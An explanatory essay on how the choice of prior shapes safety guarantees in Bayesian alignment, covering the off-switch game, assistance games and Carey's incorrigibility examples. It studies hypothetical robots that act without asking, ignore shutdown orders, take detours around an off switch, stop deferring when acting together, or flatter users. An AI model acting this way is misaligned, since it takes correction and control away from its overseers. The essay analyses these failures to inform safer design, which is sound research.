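# How the choice of prior affects safety guarantees in Bayesian AI alignment schemes

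## What a prior is and when data correct it

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Bayesian alignment proposals aim to make artificial agents safe by having them reason with probabilities about what they do not know. Such an agent starts with a set of hypotheses, about the world or about its user's wishes, and a probability for each. These starting probabilities are the prior. As observations arrive, the agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. Several of the proposals include a mathematical proof that the agent will, for example, avoid a disaster or let people switch it off. The proofs depend on assumptions about the prior, which somebody has to choose.

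Statisticians often worry little about the choice of prior, because people who start from different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same data. This is true under conditions that can be stated exactly, but those conditions fail fairly often for an agent that acts in the world. Sometimes the data that would correct the prior arrive only after the damage has occurred.

### Bayes' rule in one example

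Take a household robot whose owner wants either tea or coffee. Going by past mornings, the designer sets the prior at 90% for tea and 10% for coffee. Now the owner reaches for the left-hand cupboard. Suppose that people who want coffee do this 80% of the time and people who want tea 20% of the time. These two figures are likelihoods: the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and then rescales, so that the results add up to one:

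P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) / P(data)

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for coffee and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for tea. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become the posterior probabilities, 31% for coffee and 69% for tea, so the robot still makes tea. If the owner reaches for the same cupboard again, the probability of coffee rises to 64% and the robot makes coffee instead.

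The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds on coffee started at 1 to 9, and each reach multiplied them by four (80% over 20%), so two reaches brought them to 16 to 9. After the same two reaches, a robot with prior odds of 1 to 999 would have ended at 16 to 999, a probability under 2%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, the first robot started 3.2 bits short of even odds and each reach added 2 bits.

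A prior in this sense is a training-time choice, in place before the learning in question starts. A designer may write it down, like the 90 and the 10 above. It may also be implicit. A neural network already trained on a mass of text is more likely to make some guesses than others when it starts a new task, and those tendencies act as the prior for whatever it learns next.

### What the prior is about

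Designers are unsure how the world works, what people want, and how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and can put a prior on any of these. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a single distribution for how the environment works, its state when the agent arrives, and the reward function, a numerical score that represents human preferences.

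Designers often treat the link between behaviour and wishes differently, writing down one model of human behaviour and leaving it fixed. The link is part of the likelihood, as the 80% and the 20% were, and fixing it amounts to a prior with all its weight on one hypothesis. Suppose the owner keeps the sugar in the left-hand cupboard and takes sugar in tea. A tea drinker might then also reach for that cupboard 80% of the time, so the reach carries no information about which drink the owner wants. The robot still assumes 20%, so it shifts towards coffee at every reach and grows more confident the longer it watches. Errors like this, in the behaviour model or in any of the agent's other assumptions, are called misspecification.

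The assistance game is the standard setting for a robot that is unsure what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this game, which many authors call CIRL. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for the human's goal. At the start, θ and the first state of the world are drawn from a distribution P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀. The robot then learns about θ by watching the human act.

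Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The posterior contains everything the robot needs from the past, so a distorted posterior can affect any of its actions.

In the formal game, the prior is right by construction because the game draws the goal from the same distribution that the robot starts with. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also samples the reward parameters from a predefined distribution, and it describes most earlier experiments as small, with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. Real people's goals are not drawn from a distribution the designer chose, so the prior may be wrong when the robot assists a real person.

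### How fast data correct a prior

The cleanest result concerns independent observations, all drawn from one true distribution. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, follow the log-odds of the true theory against a single rival. They start at the prior log-odds. Each observation then adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two theories gave it, and the average addition is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the rival from the truth:

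average log-odds after t observations = prior log-odds + t × divergence

The divergence measures how much the two theories' predictions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictions are identical. In the tea example, an owner who wants coffee reaches left 80% of the time, which adds 2 bits, and does something else 20% of the time, which subtracts 2 bits. The average gain is 1.2 bits per observation, so a deficit of 3.2 bits lasts about three observations.

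A prior can also put the true theory much further behind its rival, for example by 30 bits, which is odds of about a billion to one against. If the theories differ by 0.1 bit per observation, they become equally probable after about 300 observations. At 0.01 bit, this takes about 3,000. At zero bits, the odds never change, no matter how many observations the agent makes.

If the prior odds against the true theory are a thousand times worse, correcting them takes only another hundred observations at 0.1 bit each. The waiting time depends much more on the divergence than on the prior odds. The figure of 300 observations is an average. If the two theories are bell curves of equal width with slightly different means, the standard deviation of the waiting time is roughly 90 observations, so a run of 200 or 400 would not be unusual.

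With many rival theories, the result still holds in the limit. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior on the true theory tends to one if the theories are countable and distinct and the true one has nonzero prior probability. There is no general bound on how long this takes, and an infinite list may contain rivals arbitrarily close to the truth.

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. For that case Bengio and colleagues give a weaker result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. If the true hypothesis starts at one in a thousand and δ is 1%, then with at least 99% probability it never drops below one in 100,000. This bound keeps the true hypothesis from being ruled out, but does not guarantee that it ever becomes the most probable one. The bound also stays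 proportional to the prior, however much data the agent collects.

### When data do not correct it

Data don't correct a mistaken prior if the prior assigns zero probability to the truth, if the rival hypotheses predict the same data, or if the agent never takes the action that would tell them apart. Data can also arrive too late, after the agent has made a harmful decision.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. The person has one of two shapes in mind, and the robot has to work out which. The robot learns nothing about the shape from the person's first block, because anyone building either shape would start that way. The two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior.

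The robot then puts its block on top of the first. Two blocks remain, one for the person and one for the robot. The first shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that expects competent but otherwise uncommunicative behaviour gives this move a probability of 1 under the person's actual goal and 1/2 under the other, where the blocks could go in either order. The move therefore doubles the odds of the true goal, which amounts to one bit of evidence.

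If the robot initially gave the true goal probability b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is less than a third. For example, a prior of 25% rises to only 40%. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and still completed the wrong shape. The person therefore can't prevent the mistake when the robot's prior on the wrong goal is above two thirds. More data would easily have corrected the robot's belief, but the game was over. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a short-term failure of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it.

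The remedy changes the likelihood and leaves the prior alone. The robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to signal a goal. In this game, a side block then signals one shape and a top block the other. If the person is fully rational, a single move takes the posterior to certainty from any prior strictly between zero and one. This faster learning requires a stronger assumption about people.

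Equal predictions can also cause harm over a much longer period. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in the meaning of one variable. In one theory the variable shows whether harm has occurred, and in the other it shows whether the monitoring system has recorded harm. While the monitoring works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where the prior set it, however many observations there are. If the monitoring ever breaks, the records will match the second theory, and the evidence will count against the first, which is the one the designer cares about.

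The same arithmetic applies when an agent never tries an action. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a lift. Its prior gives 2% to the hypothesis that the lift is a trap that would make it lose 1,000 units of reward, and using the lift would gain it 10 units over its whole working life. The expected loss is 20 units, so the robot always takes the stairs. This gives it no evidence about the lift, so the probability stays at 2%. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict would happen if the robot took the lift, so the divergence in the data it actually collects is zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related problem for agents that reason about their own choices: a mistaken judgement that an action is bad keeps the agent from taking it, which can remove the feedback that would have exposed the mistake. Avoiding a lift is harmless, but it is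 more serious if an agent avoids asking a person what they want.

### Realizability

The simplest case in which data cannot correct a prior is when the prior gives the truth zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. If the owner in the first example wants orange juice, the robot will go on dividing its belief between tea and coffee forever. The hypotheses with more than zero probability form the support of the prior, and realizability is the assumption that the truth is among them.

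If the prior excludes the truth, the agent's beliefs may still settle. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence from the truth. These theories predict the data best overall, but they may not be the best at predicting harm. The agent's beliefs may also never settle. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin, but its prior covers only the hypotheses that the coin lands heads one third of the time and two thirds of the time. Each head adds one bit of evidence for the second hypothesis and each tail removes one, so the log-odds follow a random walk and the agent repeatedly becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation as a problem, along with poorly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes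 directly. Bad estimates of latent variables are a problem for assistance games because a person's goal is a latent variable.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that can be honest with a user or flatter them, and looks for behaviour that persists because the agent's beliefs fit the resulting data. When the agent's model is misspecified, rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough to secure honesty.

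Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent in the real world is part of that world and smaller than it. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would already be as large as the agent. The agent therefore has no room for the true hypothesis, which realizability requires its prior to include. Realizability is even harder to satisfy when there are other learning agents, because each has to give some probability to what the others will really do, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a convergence theorem for agents that predict a universe containing themselves. The theorem still relies on a broader form of realizability, in which the agents' prior has a grain of truth about the whole universe, including their own behaviour.

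Recent safety work still openly assumes that the hypothesis class contains at least one correct model of the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state this as a requirement of their argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They support it by pointing out that their hypotheses can be expressed in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. That seems a fair defence of the ideal posterior, but it helps less with the machine that has to approximate the posterior, because the machine has finite memory.

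Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a bound that holds for every sequence of data, even when realizability fails. The bound is on a predictor's log loss, the sum of −log of the probabilities it gave to what then happened. A Bayesian mixture's log loss never exceeds that of any of its hypotheses by more than −log of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the weight is 2⁻³⁰, the total excess is at most 30 bits, however long the sequence. But the bound covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on a prior over all computable worlds, assume realizability.

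### The universal prior

One response is to choose a prior that leaves out as few hypotheses as possible. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. These programs run on a reference machine called a universal Turing machine (UTM), an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Marklund and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a Python interpreter with unlimited memory.

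A program's prior weight is the probability that the UTM would run it if each bit of the input were chosen by a coin flip, which is 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. Short programs therefore get most of the weight. A program 20 bits shorter than another gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The program length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates its predictions.

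A prior this broad cannot be computed. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, following Hilary Putnam, that any computable predictor misses some computable pattern. The proof constructs a sequence by outputting, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

The universal prior also involves a choice, because program length depends on the programming language, that is, on the UTM. Any two UTMs can imitate each other using a translation program, so their program lengths agree up to a constant. Sterkenburg disputes the common claim that this makes the choice harmless. The difference per symbol between two fixed machines vanishes as the data grow, but for any fixed data, the choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large. If a change of machine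 puts the truth 1,000 bits further behind a rival, then at 0.1 bit per observation the agent needs 10,000 more observations to make up the difference, and it makes decisions in the meantime.

### What a safety guarantee looks like

Most theorems about such agents have the form "if the prior satisfies X, then with probability Y the agent does not do Z." Often X is the condition that the truth has more than zero weight, or at least some given weight. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or policy, when its own prospects look bad enough. The performance theorem depends on the prior weight of the true environment. The safety analysis also needs a prior broad enough that the agent can never rule out an event it has not yet seen permanently bringing the worst possible reward. An agent with a narrower prior might learn faster but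 lose this caution.

In their 2026 argument about an honest predictor, Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training yields a dangerous system, measuring danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior. They acknowledge that this posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad. In that case, the guarantee doesn't cover hazards to which the posterior assigns too little probability.

The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability ranges over. In the floor on the posterior described earlier, one true theory generates the data, and the 99% refers to the randomness in that data. Other Bayesian guarantees hold on average over worlds drawn from the prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that these guarantees need the prior used for inference to match the distribution that generated the parameters. If the parameters are fixed, as the facts about our world presumably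 are, then every prior that spreads its weight over more than one possibility is misspecified in this sense, and the guarantee may fail.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a prior the designer builds into an agent is part of the agent's program and should be tested like any other part. They therefore judge the agent by the beliefs of the designer or a third party, rather than by the agent's own prior.

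## The off-switch game: how much uncertainty makes a robot defer

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy is the assistance game, in which the system serves a goal that only the human knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced that game to a single decision and proved when the robot leaves its off switch alone. If the human is rational, the proof needs only weak assumptions about the prior. But how strongly the robot prefers to wait depends heavily on the prior, and a weak preference is easily reversed if asking lowers the payoff or the human makes mistakes.

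### The game and its first theorem

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel for its user. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, which serves as its prior for the single observation in the game, the human's answer. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
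- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

Both players receive the same payoff. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's belief. Waiting is worth E[π(U) × U]. Without the human, the robot would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

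Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then improves on acting by the probability of harm times the average harm, and on switching off by the probability of benefit times the average benefit. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives (the first part of Theorem 1). Waiting is strictly best if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes (the second part), so a robot that is 99.9% sure the action is good still waits if it gives the remaining 0.1% to a bad outcome.

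The argument works only if the human's answer depends on U. If a random event unrelated to U decided whether the robot stayed on, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

Theorem 1 holds even if the robot's prior is wrong in every other respect, provided its support includes both benefit and harm. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow good actions and stop bad ones, whatever the robot believed beforehand. However, the theorem establishes only the sign of Δ, not its size.

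### The size of the incentive

Suppose the human is perfectly rational and the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the robot believes there is a 16% chance that the action is harmful, and Δ is about 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.25, that chance falls to about one in 32,000 and Δ to about 0.0000018. Theorem 1 applies in both cases, but in the second the robot has almost no reason to wait.

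Now suppose asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, perhaps because it takes up the human's time. The first robot still asks, while the second acts on its own. With a mean of 1, a robot asks only if its standard deviation is above about 0.58. Suppose the action would in fact leave the human one unit worse off. Both robots started with the same mistaken mean, but the first asks and the human stops it, while the second acts and does the damage.

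The original game has no penalty for consulting people, and its defenders can say that people who want to keep an off switch should keep any such penalty small. That would help the second robot only if the penalty for each question were less than two millionths of a unit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. A robot that keeps learning also loses the uncertainty that made it wait.

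### Humans who make mistakes

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To allow for mistakes, they let the human choose with some randomness:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the answers approach coin flips. Errors are common when little is at stake and rare when much is. Theorem 2 then gives the incentive for a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

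Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the human's responsiveness, the rate at which the probability that the human allows the action rises with U. A correction is any answer that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the value of the information in the human's answer, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. For the rational human and the robot with standard deviation 1, the terms are 0.242 and 0.159, and their difference is the 0.083 above. If σ is zero, the first term vanishes, and a robot that is certain of U waits only for a human who never gets this decision wrong.

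Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact turning point for this model. The robot waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The robot's prior puts the odds that an action is worth +u rather than −u at e^(2μu/σ²) to 1. The human's answer is evidence that can shift those odds by a factor of e^(u/β). Waiting is worthwhile when that factor is at least as large as the prior odds, which happens when 1/β is at least 2μ/σ².

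If the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot defers to any human with β up to 0.5. A human at that limit has a 12% chance of wrongly allowing an action with a utility of −1. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 lowers the limit sixteenfold, to about 0.031, where the human would make the same mistake less than once in a trillion times.

### What extra uncertainty costs

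A designer who wants more deference could make the robot less sure of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the downside of this when the designer programs the robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows the spread of U across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. To keep the robot unsure, the designer can program it to believe the estimates are noisier than they are.

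The customer's average payoff peaks when the robot's variance equals that of the true Bayesian posterior. Increasing the variance up to that point raises both deference and the payoff, while increasing it further still raises deference but lowers the payoff. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose among, probably because the robot has to pick which action to propose, and it picks badly if it discounts what the customer has told it.

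The most useful prior is therefore the accurate one, which may be too narrow to make the robot ask. When the narrow belief is accurate, acting without asking does little harm on average. But the robot also acts without asking when its narrow belief is mistaken, which is the main case an off switch is for.

### Other beliefs, and answers that mislead

Normal beliefs are convenient but often unrealistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow a belief of any shape and reduce the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. A robot that favours acting over switching off will act without asking when

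P(good) × P(human refuses a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human stops a bad action) × average loss

The left side is what the robot would lose by asking, and the right side is what it would save. (The inequality printed in the paper contains a slip and could never hold, so the form given here is the one that follows from the paper's own payoffs.) Wängberg and colleagues present the result as fully general, but five numbers are enough only if the human's error rate doesn't depend on how much is at stake, as it does in the noisy model above.

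When the human in the model makes a mistake, they act as if they were trying to minimise utility, which later authors have called artificial. The calculations still hold because the human has only two options, so any mistake is also the worst choice.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) bases an objection on the same arithmetic. His robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable user first is worth 40.5. But the user's answer could be misleading because of a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception. If the probability of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the robot does better by its own estimate if it books without asking.

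One reply is that 1.2% is too pessimistic, but Neth answers that a more confident robot would bypass the user at any error rate above zero. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the robot defers only when the error rate is below the expected loss divided by the sum of expected gain and expected loss. For the robots with normally distributed beliefs, that limit is 7% at a standard deviation of 1 and about one in 560,000 at 0.25.

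Others reply that a robot should not always obey an unreliable human, as the toddler example shows. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior, but by the same reasoning a robot with a strange prior would treat every objection as a probable mistake and carry on.

Neth also distinguishes deferring, where the robot must follow the answer, from learning, where it hears the answer and still chooses freely. Learning would never hurt the robot, but at an error rate of 2% the robot in his example books the hotel whatever the answer is. He calls the remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort".

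### Robots that keep only a best guess

In the original game, the robot's belief is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the robot forms it. The human first sends a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, here describing how taste might vary with butter. The robot updates this prior on the list and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask.

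The earlier results also hold here. The robot never does better by bypassing a rational human. If the human makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, and even then it sometimes doesn't. When sending messages lowers the payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Three other robots, each with a different approximation to the full posterior, made broadly similar decisions to one another. This suggests that designers can use approximate methods, as long as those methods track uncertainty. But the simulated utilities came from a Gaussian process, so the robot's prior belonged to the right family.

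Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the human and the robot are unlikely to share a known prior in practice. They leave open how far their results depend on the prior and whether designers could build priors that favour deference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), they add that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, which then has less reason to ask her.

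Neth's hotel example suggests one way to build such a prior. If the prior includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the booking would lose the user 10,000 units, the robot would still rather book than do nothing, but the human error rate it tolerates before it stops asking rises from 1.2% to about 21%. Adding a small probability of a very large loss therefore increases deference more than widening the belief in general. It also makes the robot less useful when nobody is there to answer, because at five chances in a thousand the robot would switch itself off rather than book. This approach works only if the human recognises the rare disastrous booking when the robot proposes it.

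### When the robot knows something the human does not

So far the human has known the value of the action, and the robot has known nothing that the human didn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their main example, a user asks a robot to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

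| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code would average −1, and a user on version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the user can then infer from a request that the code is modern. The best plan therefore has the robot bypass the user half the time, even though the user is rational, asking carries no penalty and both sides share a correct prior.

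Giving the user more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three system versions, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot asks every time. If the user sees the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Allowing limited communication between the robot and the user can also reduce deference. Always asking becomes optimal again if the robot knows nothing useful that the user doesn't, or if it can pass on everything it has observed, a condition that is hard to meet for a system that knows far more than its overseers.

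A defender of the original game can point out that the robot bypasses the user for the user's benefit, because both receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues respond that the payoffs in the model may not capture everything the user cares about. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 would destroy the user's backups, but the robot expects only a harmless failure worth −1. It would run the code without asking, and the user would have no chance to object.

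Another approach is to base deference on fixed utilities instead of uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and proves that a small set of such utilities guarantees corrigibility in a single round.

### Several robots under one human

Robots that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one manager over both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the joint profit is the weighted average of the two profits. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager's β is 1, so an agent acting alone would defer if it valued its own campaign at no more than 0.5 on average, as both agents do.

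When the two agents act together, both launch without asking. If one waits, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own campaign. By their own estimates, both agents would do better if both waited (0.39 and 0.40, compared with −0.10 and 0.10). Each agent's belief about its own campaign is compatible with deference, but their beliefs about each other's campaigns and the way the profits combine lead them not to defer.

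When the values of the two actions add up, a group of agents defers if and only if each member would defer alone. Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems so that values come close to adding up, or rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting. In their model, an agent with a mean of 0.4 defers alone, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 when both agents act is enough to stop it from deferring.

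An earlier two-robot study, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), examined how deference varied with the robots' beliefs about the human's preferences and reliability. In some cases, a robot became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. A designer therefore cannot assume that widening the prior or training the supervisor will increase deference.

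### Whether the robot wants the answer at all

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by taking free information before a decision, provided it is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth's other main objection is that AI agents may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because the information could mislead it. An agent that works with a set of probabilities instead of one may also turn it down.

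Another difficulty is that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Real agents will therefore approximate it, and an advanced agent would presumably know that it does so. Neth argues that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation where it should refuse free information.

One of Neth's referees suggested that designers could avoid risk-averse agents. Neth agrees but thinks this has a drawback, since many people are averse to risk and may want their assistants to be too. His argument about updating errors is sound, but it shows only that exceptions exist. A small chance of a bad update should rarely reverse the choice if Δ is large, though it easily could if Δ is two millionths of a unit.

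Neth gives two replies to the suggestion that such failures would be rare. First, a single failure could be irreversible, for example if a robot's plan to fight climate change permanently turned the sky orange. Second, people mislead others about their preferences often enough that nobody has good grounds for calling such failures rare.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects instead that the result assumes the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such an agent is itself a hard open problem.

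Designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down a correct reward function. Neth's most serious objection is that there is no reason to think a correct prior over human preferences is any easier to write. That may be too pessimistic for a single decision. The robot will ask if the expected harm is large enough relative to the expected gain and the human's error rate, even if the rest of the prior is wrong, and the designer can overstate the harm on purpose. But a capable robot will consider actions its designer never imagined, and the prior has to assign enough expected harm to those as well.

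## Assistance games when the prior over human goals is wrong

In the off-switch game, a robot waits for the human because her answer gives it information about what she wants. That incentive depends on the robot's model of her goals, which the programmer may get wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines such errors in a series of small games. In several of them, a single mistake leaves the human with no instruction that would help. Other critics expect the incentive to disappear even without a programming error, because a robot that has finished learning has no further reason to ask.

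### A sign error

The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. She tells the robot which action to take, but it doesn't have to obey. In nine cases out of ten, the robot has the right formula. In the tenth, it uses 2 + 52θ instead, and its model doesn't allow for the formula being wrong.

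| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better under either value of θ, so its correct prior on θ makes no difference. It still chooses the risky action when ordered to play safe, because its formula treats that order as a mistake that a human is equally likely to make under either value of θ, and the likelihoods cancel. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. Her payoff in every other case is at most 2, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Even if she always gives the correct order, her average payoff is −1.05.

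Carey then adds an off switch. On its way to the risky outcome, the robot passes through a state where the human can order it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. If the robot decides for itself whether to comply, nothing changes, because it compares 0 with 2 or 54. If the designers hard-code compliance, the human can ask for the safe action every time and shut down any robot that does something else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. (She could raise this to 1.45 by asking for the risky action whenever θ is 0.)

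Hard-coding stops working if the robot can reach the risky outcome by another route that bypasses the switch. The robot assumes that people occasionally give random orders, and a faulty robot treats any shutdown order as random. It therefore has a reason to take the other route, however rare random orders are, and the loss of 2.5 returns.

Designers might instead reward the robot for shutting down. With a reward of 100, working robots shut down as well, and the game is worth nothing. Another scheme, utility indifference, gives the robot a shutdown reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to receive by carrying on. In Carey's simple version, a small difference in reward then determines whether the human can stop the robot. If a detour around the off switch would lower its reward by 0.01, the robot takes the normal route and can be stopped, but it takes the detour if that would raise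 its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse parts of the switch.

### The same failure from a wrong prior

Carey says that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification", but does not work through an example. The calculations in the rest of this part use the same game but are not Carey's.

If the human gives the best order 99% of the time and picks at random the other 1%, half of her random picks are right by luck, so she orders the safe action 99.5% of the time when θ is 1 and 0.5% when θ is 0. A robot with the correct formula therefore multiplies its odds on θ = 1 by 199 when she orders the safe action.

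The robot prefers the safe action once its probability for θ = 1 exceeds 1/52, which is odds of 1 to 51. One order multiplies the odds by 199, so it is enough only if the prior odds were better than 1 to 10,149 (51 × 199). If the prior probability is below about 1 in 10,150, the robot still takes the risky action after updating correctly on the order.

For example, if the robot's prior probability that θ is 1 is 1 in 20,000, it rises to about 1% after the order. The robot then values the risky action at 1.49, but the human loses 50 if θ is 1. If one robot in ten has this prior, she loses 2.5 on average, the same as from the sign error. Few designers would choose 1 in 20,000 with only two hypotheses, but a designer who spreads a prior evenly over 20,000 possible goals gives each goal that probability, and perhaps only one of them makes the action harmful.

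The human can repeat the order. If the robot treats her slips as independent, each order multiplies the odds by 199, so two orders lower the critical prior to about 1 in 2 million. Four orders are enough to overcome even a prior of 1 in a billion.

Suppose the robot believes that anyone who is wrong about this has misread the situation and will be wrong every time. A human who has given the order once would then repeat it under either value of θ, so repetition adds no evidence and the factor stays at 199 even if she gives the order a hundred times. A similar limit applies if some mistakes are passing slips and others are lasting. If the chance of a lasting mistake in favour of the safe action is 0.5%, repetition cannot raise the factor above 200.

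Designers can't avoid this by programming the robot to treat all errors as independent. People hold on to mistaken views, and a robot that counted every repetition as new evidence would soon be certain of whatever a confused person kept telling it.

Another option is for the robot to treat each order as stronger evidence of what the human wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot which reads human actions as deliberate signals responds better to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. Earlier critics had worried that such a robot would be more sensitive to modelling errors. In Carey's game, stronger signals would mean a factor well above 199. A mistaken prior would then do less harm, but an order given by mistake could do more.

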